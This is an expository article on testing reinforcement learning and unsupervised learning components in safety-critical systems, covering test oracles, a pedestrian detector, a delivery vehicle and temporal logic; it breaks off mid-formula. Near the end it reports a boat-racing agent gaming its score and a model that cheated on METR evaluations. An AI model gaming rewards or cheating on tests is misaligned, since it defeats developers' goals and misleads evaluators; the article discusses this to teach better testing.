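# Testing reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning components in safety-critical systems without ground truth

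## Test oracles, labels and the three kinds of learning

A machine learning component is software whose behaviour comes from data or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use such components to flag unusual sensor readings or steer vehicles, for example. They test them like other software, by running them on selected inputs and checking what they do. Checking is easy enough when somebody has written down the right answers beforehand. For components built with unsupervised learning or reinforcement learning, there is usually no such list, so the tester has to reach a verdict by other means. This difficulty becomes pressing when the component is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output can injure people.

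### What a test consists of

In a test, the tester chooses an input, runs the system on it, observes the behaviour and decides whether it was right. Much of the vocabulary for these steps comes from a survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), which defines inputs and outputs broadly. An input is anything that can change the system's behaviour, including device settings and sensor readings. An output is anything a tester can observe and interpret, including the running time or the heat the hardware gives off. These broad definitions are useful for learned components, because a vehicle's input is a whole arrangement of objects around it and its output is a journey.

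A test oracle is the means of reaching a verdict on a test. Formally, it is a function that takes a record of the tester's actions and the system's responses, and returns true or false. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle returns true for a run with input $i$ and output $o$ exactly when $o = i^2$. The function may be partial, so that some records get no verdict. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false.

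In this vocabulary, ground truth is an imaginary oracle that gives the right verdict on every run. Barr and colleagues concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases, but it is a standard for judging real oracles. An oracle is sound if every run it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct run. An unsound oracle accepts some faulty runs, and an incomplete one rejects some correct ones. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors misses and false alarms, and describes an oracle as a heuristic, an aid to a decision that sometimes leads the tester wrong.

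Since oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, a tester needs to know which way a given oracle errs. This is hard to find out because, as *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) points out, every test run uses the oracle without testing it, so the oracle's own faults go unnoticed. The paper proposes adapting mutation testing, in which testers deliberately plant a fault in a program to see whether their tests catch it, by planting the fault in the oracle instead. Checks of this kind are still uncommon, at least for oracles built on large language models. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of such oracles, found that only 13 of 83 studies used planted faults to measure what their oracles could detect.

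### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. According to Barr and colleagues, Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) drew attention to programs that people write to find an answer nobody yet knows. Software that predicts the stresses in a bridge of a new design is one example.

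"Non-testable" is too strong a term, because Davis and Weyuker proposed a way to test such programs. Their pseudo-oracle is a second program that a different team writes to do the same job. If the two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Matching outputs don't prove that either program is correct, because several implementations can contain the same errors, as Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) warn in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*.

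A tester can also check how outputs relate to each other without knowing the correct value of any of them. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. Because $e^{a} \times e^{-a} = 1$ for every $a$, a tester who doesn't know the value of $e^{0.3}$ can still check that a program's outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 multiply to 1, give or take rounding. The check takes little effort and catches real faults, but it is unsound because a program that computed $2^x$ by mistake would pass it.

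Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the test verdict. The last row of the table gives the number of publications on testing without an automated oracle, which in practice means helping the person who must judge the results.

| Kind of oracle | Source of the verdict | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification of the intended behaviour | A line in the code asserts that a tank level is never negative | 317 |
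| Derived | Other evidence about the system: documentation, earlier versions, other runs | The previous release gave a different output | 245 |
| Implicit | General knowledge that holds for nearly all programs | The program crashed | 76 |
| Human | A person who inspects the behaviour | An engineer finds the output implausible | 56 |

Formal specifications are scarce, and those that exist soon fall out of date. A derived oracle repeats the faults of its source. Regression testing, for example, compares a new version with its predecessor and assumes the predecessor was right. An implicit oracle requires no knowledge of the application, but an event that is a fault in one system can be normal in another. For a tool built to find crashes, a crash may be the desired result. The remaining option is to have people judge the output, but they are slow and make mistakes too. Barr and colleagues cite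 a study by Staats and colleagues of a tool that infers general properties of a program from its runs. People have to remove the false properties by hand, and in that study they misjudged half of them.

### Three kinds of learning

The kinds of machine learning differ in what the learner receives during training, and this settles what a tester can compare against afterwards.

In supervised learning, the data are pairs $(x, y)$ of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, such as "bicycle". The developers hold back some of the pairs and, after training, compare the model's outputs on those inputs with the labels. Machine learning researchers usually mean only this by "testing". Marijan and Gotlieb explain that software testers use the word more broadly, to include robustness, reliability and how the component behaves with the rest of the system. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*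 (Seca, 2021) describes the data as the oracle in supervised learning.

The labelled data are a fallible oracle. Seca mentions a picture of a bucket of oranges. "Bucket" and "oranges" are equally defensible labels, but the comparison will count whichever one the annotator didn't choose as an error. People also sometimes bias labels on purpose. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, give the example of a rule that at least three experts check each image in a skin-lesion data set and label it "cancerous" when in doubt. This is sensible for a melanoma classifier, but a tester who treats these cautious opinions as fact will misjudge the classifier's errors.

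In unsupervised learning the learner receives the inputs $x$ and nothing else. There is no target to predict, as Seca puts it, and the aim is a model of the patterns in the data, often of how probable different inputs are. A clustering divides the inputs into groups of similar items. An anomaly detector flags inputs that are unlike the bulk of the data. One common design estimates a probability density $\hat p(x)$ from the training data and flags a new input when

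$$-\log \hat p(x) > \theta .$$

The left-hand side is the anomaly score, which grows as the input becomes less likely. The developers choose the threshold $\theta$. The rule measures only how rare an input is, and whether rare inputs are faulty depends on the machine.

Reinforcement learning usually starts without a data set. An agent, the program that learns, acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Over many attempts, the training procedure shifts the agent's behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. Unlike a label, which gives the right output, the reward only scores the action the agent took, so it does not show whether another action would have been better. The developers also write the formula for the reward, and that formula may not capture what they wanted.

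### A delivery vehicle and a gearbox

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL, their method for arguing that a reinforcement learning component is safe, on a small simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle has to carry goods to a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The positions of the vehicle, goal, unsafe zones and obstacle change at random from one mission to the next. The vehicle has three rings of 16 range sensors, one ring each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle, so its controller receives 48 numbers at each time step. The controller returns two numbers, a speed between −1 and 1 for each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and loses one per time step, even when it stands still.

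The vehicle can fail in several ways. If it runs out of energy before reaching the goal, the goods do not arrive. The unsafe zones represent hazards such as radiation or magnetism, and spending about 20 time steps in them over a mission puts the goods at substantial risk. A collision with the obstacle badly damages the vehicle and ends the mission, and the operators who retrieve the vehicle are then at risk themselves. This risk to people is only indirect, but it is enough to make the vehicle safety-critical in the strict sense, which damage to the goods alone would not.

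In the other example, which is invented, an accelerometer measures vibration in the gearbox of a factory crane's hoist. Once a minute while the crane is working, a program turns a short recording into a list of numbers, $x$. Engineers train an anomaly detector on a year of these recordings, without labels. The detector scores each new recording with the density rule given above, and the crane stops for an inspection whenever the score exceeds the threshold. No gear tooth broke during the training year, but nobody took the gearbox apart to check whether any tooth had begun to crack.

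Like a test oracle, the detector can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. It is safety-critical because a cracked tooth that it misses stays in service until the tooth breaks and the load falls, possibly on someone. A false alarm costs money by stopping the crane unnecessarily, but it can also reduce safety. A crew that has opened a healthy gearbox five times may well switch the detector off, leaving later cracks undetected.

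### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical description, the Markov decision process. In plain words, the world is at each moment in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the present state, the action and perhaps chance, but on nothing earlier. With each move comes a reward. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as

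$$M = \langle \mathcal S, \mathcal A, R, P, \gamma, \mathcal S_{\text{init}} \rangle .$$

For the delivery vehicle, the set of states $\mathcal S$ contains every possible combination of the arrangement of vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle and the remaining energy. The set of actions $\mathcal A$ contains the possible pairs of wheel speeds. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and the transition function $P$ determines which state comes next. The set $\mathcal S_{\text{init}}$ contains the states in which a mission can begin. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

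A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. Imrie and colleagues define it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions,

$$\pi : \mathcal S \to \mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal A),$$

and a tester can make such a policy deterministic by always taking the most likely action. In the vehicle a neural network plays this part, and the 48 sensor readings stand in for the state. The remaining energy is not among them, so this policy has no way to drive differently when the energy is nearly gone.

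One complete run of a policy, from a starting state to an end state, is an episode, and the record of it is a trajectory:

$$\tau = \bigl(s_0,\ (a_t, r_t, s_t)_{t=1}^{l}\bigr) .$$

The record opens with the starting state $s_0$ and then adds three entries for each of the $l$ steps: the action $a_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the state $s_t$ that follows. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted:

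$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at the first step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward at the tenth step adds $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. A policy's value at a state $s$ is its average return when it starts from $s$, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb E[G(\tau) \mid s_0 = s]$. Training is a search for a policy with the highest possible value.

Testing a policy fits the scheme of input, run and verdict fairly well. Betten and colleagues use a starting state and a key that fixes all the simulator's random numbers as the input, so the same deterministic policy always produces the same trajectory from it. Their oracle then assigns a pass or a fail to the whole trajectory.

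### What "no ground truth" can mean

The phrase covers three situations that call for different remedies, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Sometimes no correct answer exists. Suppose the factory's engineers cluster the gearbox recordings. One algorithm groups them by the weight of the load, another by the speed of the hoist, and a third by the temperature of the oil. All three groupings reflect real differences between the recordings, and none is the single correct one. Expert labels would not resolve this, because the experts would first need to know what the grouping is for. Once somebody names a purpose, such as deciding when to change the oil, a tester can examine whether one grouping serves it better than another.

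The anomaly detector, by contrast, has a correct answer to find, because a tooth either has a crack or does not. But somebody has to open the gearbox to check, and cracks are so rare that a year of recordings may contain none. In other cases, the correct answer exists but the testing tools do not provide it. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) deals with a neural network for Mars exploration that divides images into regions. Space simulators can supply the test images, but they do not output the correct division.

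Where correct labels exist, companies can often buy some of them from labelling firms, at a price that Seca calls potentially high. Marijan and Gotlieb describe one way to spend that budget well. The method, DeepGini, ranks unlabelled inputs by how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities over the possible classes, so that people label the doubtful cases first. It helps little with inputs on which the classifier is wrong and highly confident. Inspection also cannot settle how much ordinary wear a gear may show before a detector should stop treating it as normal, because that limit has no correct value until someone chooses it.

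For the delivery vehicle, nobody can say which wheel speeds are right for a given arrangement of objects, and several choices may be equally good. Imrie and colleagues observe that the people responsible for such a system usually do not know which actions are good in which states, since the agent is meant to learn this. They conclude that testers should judge sequences of steps, because single state-action pairs are so hard to classify as safe or unsafe. A collision, however, is obvious to any observer, so it can serve as a partial oracle without knowledge of the best action, much like a crash in ordinary software. Used alone, this oracle is badly unsound, because a vehicle that never moves would pass.

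A model checker can sometimes find the right action. This program analyses every possible behaviour of a mathematical model, so if the environment is small and the model is complete, it can calculate the value of every action in every state. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses such results as the oracle for language models that explain an agent's behaviour. The delivery vehicle's position and sensor readings vary continuously, so no finite table could list exact values for every state.

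## Where the test procedure for supervised components breaks down

The established way to test a supervised component is to specify the conditions in which it should work, sample inputs from those conditions, label them, and withhold some from the developers. Testers then measure the component's error rates on the withheld inputs, compare them with limits fixed in advance, and check that small changes to an input do not substantially change the output. Much of this procedure fails, for different reasons, when the component is an anomaly detector, a clustering model or a policy.

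### The procedure on a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the whole procedure for one supervised component, the neural network in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the network finds one.

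The declared conditions make up the operational design domain. The engineers deliberately limited SMIRK's to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They scripted 4,928 scenarios with different pedestrians, speeds, angles and distances, and the simulator labeled every image with the pedestrian's outline. One set of images went to development and another to the developers' own tests. Engineers from a different company, who had no part in building the network, used the remaining set for the final verification. No pedestrian figure appears in more than one set.

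Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 400 of them with a pedestrian, and a detector outputs yes or no for each. A confusion matrix groups the outputs by label so that the errors can be counted.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 376 | 24 |
| No pedestrian | 6 | 594 |

The miss rate is 24/400, or 6%, and the false alarm rate is 6/600, or 1%. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so this detector would narrowly pass. With 400 independent images of pedestrians, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the true miss rate could well be above the limit. Overall accuracy, here 97%, is a poor substitute for the two rates. If only 40 of the 1,000 images contained a pedestrian, a detector that never reported one would still be 96% accurate.

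Real detectors draw a box around the pedestrian, and Borg and colleagues accept a detection if the drawn box and the labelled box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. The bottom right cell of the matrix, which counts true negatives, is then no longer meaningful, because every image contains countless places with no pedestrian and no box. The engineers therefore limit the number of false alarms per image instead of the false alarm rate.

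The last step is robustness. In its usual mathematical form, the tester takes a test input $x$ and demands that the component $f$ give the same output for every input $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

For a pedestrian detector this is a sensible demand, since nobody stops being a pedestrian when a few pixels change.

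### Representative inputs

The engineers responsible for the crane's gearbox can list its normal loads, speeds and oil temperatures, but not every fault. One reason to use an anomaly detector is to catch faults that nobody foresaw. The operational design domain therefore describes the inputs that the detector should not flag, but contains little about those it should.

Representative sampling does not help here, since a full year's recordings (120,000 if the crane works 2,000 hours) may include no cracked tooth. Supervised test sets have a milder form of this problem. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) warn that such sets may under-represent critical scenarios, so that results on them extrapolate poorly to the whole operational design domain. They propose adding inputs chosen to expose defects, and both of their example components,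 a stop sign recogniser and a program that finds railway tracks in images, scored worse on the enriched sets. This approach requires testers to know what to collect, such as more photographs of pedestrians at dusk, and they have nothing definite to look for when gearbox faults are unforeseen.

SMIRK contains an anomaly detector, which rejects camera images unlike those used in training. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and it flags images with a large reconstruction error. The engineers set the threshold at roughly the point where the number of rejected images matched the number of outliers in their validation data. They knew the number of outliers because they had added them, as simple geometric shapes, so the test still relied on labels. The resulting error rates apply to cylinders and cubes but may not apply to other outliers, such as deer.

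With a policy, the tester can sample the starting states, but the policy's own actions determine every state after that. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, call this "active acquisition" when it happens during training, and it happens in testing too. The difference from supervised testing is visible in the quantity that the tester wants to estimate. Let $e$ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The error rates of a supervised component $f$ and a policy $\pi$ are then

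$$\mathbb E_{x \sim D}\,[\,e(f, x)\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\,[\,e(\pi, s)\,].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs in the operational design domain, which stays the same whichever component the tester evaluates. The distribution $d^{\pi}$ covers the states that $\pi$ visits, so the policy affects its error rate through both the actions it chooses and the states it reaches. A delivery vehicle that keeps to the edge of its area rarely comes near the obstacle, so its journey logs contain little evidence of how it would behave there.

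The states within one mission are also similar, so its 250 steps do not count as 250 independent tests. Video has the same problem. If the 400 pedestrian images in the example came from 40 clips of ten nearly identical frames, the margin of error would be about three times as wide. For a policy, testers can fix this by treating each episode as one test and drawing the starting states independently. The statistics are then valid again, but each test requires simulating a whole mission.

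### Labels and error counts

For the gearbox detector, the tester knows only how many recordings were flagged and how many were not, which are the column totals of the confusion matrix. Inspections can show which flags were right, but the tester can't measure the miss rate without also opening gearboxes that were not flagged. If the detector flags far more held-out recordings than it flagged in the training year, something has changed, but the count alone can't show whether the gearbox is wearing out or the threshold was badly placed. A clustering has no confusion matrix, because the cluster numbers are arbitrary and the right grouping depends on its purpose.

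A label for a policy would be the correct action in a given state. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the delivery vehicle could pass on either side, a test with the label "left" counts a good right turn as an error. A label also can't be used to determine whether driving at full speed towards the obstacle is wrong, because that depends on whether the vehicle turns in time. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the data sets of the supervised procedure with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification, and state their requirements for whole missions. For instance, the vehicle must reach its goal with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions.

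Zhang, Song and colleagues report that testers of reinforcement learning software often rely on human judges to assess an agent's behaviour. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, consider this far too slow for the range of situations an agent meets. They add that the highest achievable return is usually unknown, so a tester cannot tell how far a policy falls short of it. Such a shortfall can affect safety as well as efficiency. In one of their examples, a delivery robot that picks congested routes is more likely to have an accident or run out of battery, though no single choice of street looks like a failure.

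### Errors over many steps

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports that most work on verifying neural networks looks at single calls to the network, such as the classification of one image. An error rate per call can be badly misleading for a policy.

If a policy makes a serious mistake in one step out of a thousand, the probability of completing a 250-step mission without one is $0.999^{250}$, or about 0.78, so about 22% of missions contain at least one. This assumes a constant mistake rate, which is optimistic because a mistake can take the vehicle into an arrangement of objects that the policy rarely met in training, where it is more likely to make another. If the rate rises to one in ten after the first mistake and stays there, the average number of mistakes per mission rises from 0.25 to about 3.1. A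 tester who checked single decisions, using states from flawless missions, would measure a rate of one in a thousand in both cases.

Errors can also cancel. A vehicle that drifts slightly to the left may steer back at the next step, so a test that counted every drift as a failure would reject a good policy. Testers have to run the whole episode to see whether the errors cancel.

This applies to supervised components too. SMIRK's requirements also state that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. If misses were independent from image to image, a detector with a 6% miss rate would meet that limit in only about 97% of sequences. Misses would probably cluster, because a pose that the network fails to detect in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later, and this would lower that percentage.

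### Why a fixed test set goes stale

Developers can reuse the old test set after retraining a pedestrian detector, because the correct label for each image does not depend on the network. A recorded trajectory is valid for testing a retrained reinforcement learning policy only up to the first step where the policy acts differently. The rest of the recording shows a sequence of events that the new policy would not have produced.

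Stored starting states stay useful for longer, since the tester can run the new policy from each one and get a new result. But testers often collect these states because the old policy failed from them, and a new policy may not fail from the same ones. Betten and colleagues measured how well such tests transfer between policies. They trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games, using the same algorithm and amount of training, so that the policies differed mainly because of chance events in training. They then collected starting states from which one policy failed and ran 20 similarly strong policies from them. On average, about 88% of those policies also failed in Space Invaders, compared with about 25% in Breakout.

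A retrained Breakout policy would therefore pass most of the tests its predecessor failed without being any better overall. It would fail in other situations, and the tester would have to search for those again. The old tests are still worth running because they can show that a known fault has returned, but passing them is only weak evidence that the new policy is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the task, as the gap between the two games shows, and a tester cannot know it in advance without training several policies.

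### Robustness when there is no label to preserve

Under the robustness condition, a change of output counts as a fault, but for the delivery vehicle a change may be correct. If the obstacle is straight ahead, moving it a centimetre to the left can make the right-hand route shorter, and a good policy may switch to it. An unchanged output doesn't show that the policy is safe either, since it may drive into the obstacle both times.

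Many studies have nevertheless borrowed the method, testing agents by perturbing their states or actions. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) criticises this practice because it often produces unrealistic states and measures robustness instead of compliance with requirements. On the delivery vehicle, for example, an obstacle normally affects several neighbouring sensors at once, so altering a single reading may create a pattern that no real arrangement of objects would produce. Such a test still helps show how the vehicle behaves with a broken sensor, but not whether it drives safely when its sensors work.

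For the gearbox detector, the condition can favour the wrong behaviour. An early crack changes the vibration only slightly, so a detector whose output never responded to slight changes would miss it.

Mazouni and colleagues discuss tests of supervised networks that add rain or fog to road images and check that the output stays the same. But the altered image may call for a different output, so these tests can report faults where the network behaved correctly. An unchanged output is still a reasonable default for supervised components. Testers have no such default for a policy or an anomaly detector, so they have to work out which changes should alter the output, and how.

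### Difficulties of kind and of degree

Supervised components pose testing problems of their own, so policies and unsupervised components are not simply harder to test. Sahu and Carlan consider it infeasible to measure a supervised component's miss rate over all real-world situations, and the labels are open to dispute. In one SMIRK image, a single pixel of the pedestrian probably lies below the visible arm, and it stretches the labelled box so far that the network's tighter box counts as an error, even though braking for that pedestrian would still have been correct.

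Policies have a partial oracle that supervised components lack, the crash, and a simulator can record thousands of crashes without an annotator. In the experiments by Betten and colleagues, a policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps, which takes almost no effort to check. But comparing policies with supervised components is fair only if both are tested in the same setting. SMIRK's engineers also used a simulator to get labels without annotators, and those labels covered every image, while a crash check detects only one kind of failure. On a real road, people have to annotate the detector's images, and recording the policy's crashes means damaging vehicles.

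A crash does not always reveal a fault in the policy, because the test may have been impossible to pass. Betten and colleagues confirmed that roughly 40% to 90% of their tests were solvable, depending on the game and the method of generating tests, meaning that at least one of their policies survived. They suspect that many of the others were impossible. A tester can attribute a failure to the policy only if it was avoidable, meaning that some other policy would have succeeded from the same starting state.

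One way to sort the difficulties is by whether they would disappear if labels, inspections and test runs were free. Those that would disappear differ only in degree from the difficulties of testing supervised components.

| Difficulty | If labels, inspections and runs were free | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Faults are rare in representative data | Testers could gather data until there were enough faults | Degree |
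| Nobody knows whether the gearbox has a crack | Inspectors could open it after every recording | Degree |
| No clustering is the correct one | Someone would still have to name a purpose | Kind |
| Errors build up over steps | Testers could run as many whole episodes as they liked | Degree |
| The policy's actions select its test states | Each new policy would still need new runs | Kind |
| Several actions are acceptable | Testers could compare the returns, but someone would still have to decide what is good enough | Partly both |
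| An unchanged output may be wrong | Someone would still have to say what should change | Kind |

The dependence of test states on actions is the most important entry for anyone testing a vehicle, but it does not really separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning. When SMIRK's engineers collected their images, the car stood still, so the network's output could not affect the next image. In use, the car brakes, which changes the camera's view. Borg and colleagues therefore test the complete system in simulated scenarios as well as the network on stored images. Similarly, a network that learns to steer from recordings of human drivers is supervised, yet its steering affects its later inputs, just as the delivery vehicle's actions do. A stored test set is not enough for any component whose outputs affect its later inputs, however the developers trained it.

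### The research on testing these systems

Industry has tended to postpone the harder cases. Delseny and colleagues, a group with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, limited their 2021 analysis of certification to supervised components that finish learning before they enter service. They called this a reasonable first step.

Academic work on testing reinforcement learning has grown since then, but from a small base. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) found 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, about 28 of them (57%) from 2023 and 2024. They describe their review as the first on testing such systems, although Mazouni and colleagues had already reviewed 18 papers on the overlapping subject of testing and verifying neural network policies. Most of those 18 papers appeared in the three years before the Mazouni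 review.

The 49 studies deal mostly with single agents, robustness and safety. The emphasis on robustness is a little surprising because the idea fits a policy awkwardly. Sunba and colleagues list eleven gaps, including a lack of real-world validation and a lack of tests for fairness and generalisation (performance in situations unlike those in training). They also describe four wider challenges. Randomness makes fault detection inconsistent, and methods for checking whether a system has been tested enough scale badly. Failures are hard to identify because their definitions are specific to reinforcement learning, and the studies rely on simple tasks and underdeveloped test oracles.

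That last weakness limits what anyone can infer from the field's results, including those above. Betten et al. used four small arcade games. He et al., writing after the review's cut-off, used three classic control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and two simulated walking machines. Neither study involved a physical system that could hurt someone.

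## Writing pass and fail rules for a learned policy

A pass or fail rule for a policy usually combines a check on one trajectory, such as whether the vehicle hit the obstacle, with a limit on how often trajectories may fail that check. A requirement that contains a probability needs both, because one collision is not enough to tell whether a vehicle collides in more than one mission out of ten.

### The delivery vehicle's three requirements

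Imrie and colleagues wrote three safety requirements for their delivery vehicle. The first, a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching the destination with energy left, is easy to turn into an oracle. If $g_t$ is the distance still to go at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the remaining energy, a mission passes when

$$g_t = 0 \ \text{ and } \ e_t > 0 \quad \text{for some step } t,$$

and the policy passes when a randomly arranged mission has at least a 60% chance of passing. The developers measured 60.2% in 1,000 missions, which is too close to the limit to settle the matter without more runs.

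The second requirement is that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". This could limit each visit to a zone or the total time in zones over a mission. The total fits the hazard analysis behind the requirement better, since the analysis attributes the risk to cumulative exposure. But the test results give only the average total over all missions (15.9 steps in the developers' test), and comparing that average with 20 treats the requirement as a limit on the average, which is a third interpretation.

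Suppose a vehicle drives four missions. It avoids the zones in two of them, makes three visits of 9 steps each in another, and stays in one zone for 25 steps in the last.

| Reading of the limit | Figures to compare with 20 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each visit | Longest visits of 0, 0, 9 and 25 steps | One mission fails |
| Total per mission | Totals of 0, 0, 27 and 25 steps | Two missions fail |
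| Average total | 13 steps | The policy passes |

The average is the worst choice for safety, because a mission that avoids the zones does nothing for the goods damaged on another.

Under the third requirement, the vehicle must avoid colliding with the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". Read literally, this requires a 0.1 probability of avoiding a collision, so a vehicle that crashed in nine missions out of ten would pass. The formula that Imrie and colleagues gave to their model checker shows that they meant a collision probability of at most 0.1. It's still unclear whether "any mission" means a mission chosen at random or every possible arrangement of objects.

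The vehicle passes if the requirements apply only to the average mission, but not if they must also hold in specific situations. In 500 random missions, the verification team measured a 60.8% success rate and an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 missions that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, the success rate was 57.6% and the average was 23.5 steps. The team concluded that the vehicle failed the first two requirements in this situation and that the developers should revise their plans.

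Translating a requirement into a formula can introduce further faults. In the paper's definition of the vehicle's state, code 2 means a collision and code 3 means reaching the goal, but the formulas for the requirements swap the two codes. Together, these formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the error is probably in the text and not in the experiment. A tester can catch such errors by running the oracle on a few made-up trajectories whose verdicts are obvious, including a vehicle that never moves, one that collides and one that arrives just as its energy reaches zero.

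### Signal temporal logic

To write a rule in a formal language, the tester has to choose between such readings before testing starts. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004), suits policies because its formulas describe how measured quantities change over time. The operator $\mathbf G$ means "always" and $\mathbf F$ means "eventually", and a subscript on either one limits it to a time interval.

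Each formula also has a robustness margin, a number that shows how comfortably a trajectory meets the requirement or how badly it breaks it. Suppose a vehicle must always stay more than 2 m away from a person. If $d(t)$ is the distance at time $t$, the requirement and its margin are

$$\varphi = \mathbf G_{[0,T]}\,(d(t) > 2), \qquad \rho(\varphi) = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\,(d(t) - 2).$$

A trajectory with a closest approach of 2.3 m has a margin of +0.3 and passes, while one with a closest approach of 1.6 m has a margin of −0.4 and fails. For an "always" requirement, the tester takes the minimum margin over the trajectory, because one bad moment is enough to break the requirement. For "eventually", the tester takes the maximum, because one good moment is enough to meet it. When two requirements are joined with "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two. With "or" it is the larger,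 and "not" reverses the sign of a margin. A margin of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the trajectory passes, so the tester has to decide whether touching the limit is acceptable.

The two main readings of the unsafe-zone requirement become different formulas. Let $z(t)$ be the distance to the centre of the nearest zone, which has a radius of 0.2 m, and let $u(t)$ be the number of steps spent in zones so far. Then

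$$\mathbf G\,\mathbf F_{[0,20]}\,(z(t) > 0.2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf G\,(u(t) \le 20)$$

limit each visit and the total respectively. Under the first formula, every 21 consecutive steps must include at least one outside the zones. Basic signal temporal logic has no operator for adding up time, so the second formula needs the counter $u$ as an extra signal. Neither formula contains a probability, so the tester still has to add a limit on how many missions may fail.

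Margins help find near misses, and search methods can use them to look for starting states that bring a policy closer to failure. But averaging margins can hide a failure, since +0.3, +0.3 and −0.4 average to a positive number. Combining a distance requirement with a time requirement compares metres with time steps, which leaves the verdict correct but distorts any ranking of near misses. Dividing each margin by a typical value for its quantity reduces the distortion.

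The margin also depends on how often the simulator records the distance, because the vehicle can come closer between two records. If the distance changes by at most 5 m per second and the records are 0.1 seconds apart, the true closest approach can be up to 0.25 m less than the smallest recorded distance. A recorded margin of +0.3 is therefore still a safe pass, but a margin of +0.2 could be a failure.

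### Why the training reward is a poor oracle

Developers choose a reward to help the agent learn, so a pass rule based on high return may be a poor measure of whether the policy does what they need. The delivery vehicle earns reward for reducing its distance to the goal, with penalties of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Without discounting, its total reward for progress is proportional to the difference between its starting and final distances from the goal. A vehicle that stops just short of the goal therefore earns almost all of that reward even though it fails the mission.

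This return also does not account for energy. Training episodes last up to 500 steps and the energy lasts 250, so a vehicle that takes more than 250 steps to arrive can get as high a return as one that arrives in time. Under the cumulative reading, the twenty-first step in an unsafe zone turns a pass into a fail, but it lowers the return by only 0.1. Imrie and colleagues advise developers to assume that they can learn very little about the agent's overall behaviour from the reward. They imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might endanger the goods without affecting its return.

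*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. A simple check that the boat finished the race would have caught this failure, which an oracle based on the score would have missed.

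The choice of pass rule can matter far more than the number of test runs. In June 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published an estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. More test runs would not have narrowed this range, because it came from how METR defined a pass.

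The return is still useful for tracking training progress, and a sudden drop is a good reason to investigate. To judge safety, testers should measure the hazards directly, even if the reward already penalizes them.

### Avoidable failures

Even with a good rule, a failed test counts against the policy only if the failure was avoidable. In symbols, a failure of policy $\pi$ on test $x$ is avoidable when

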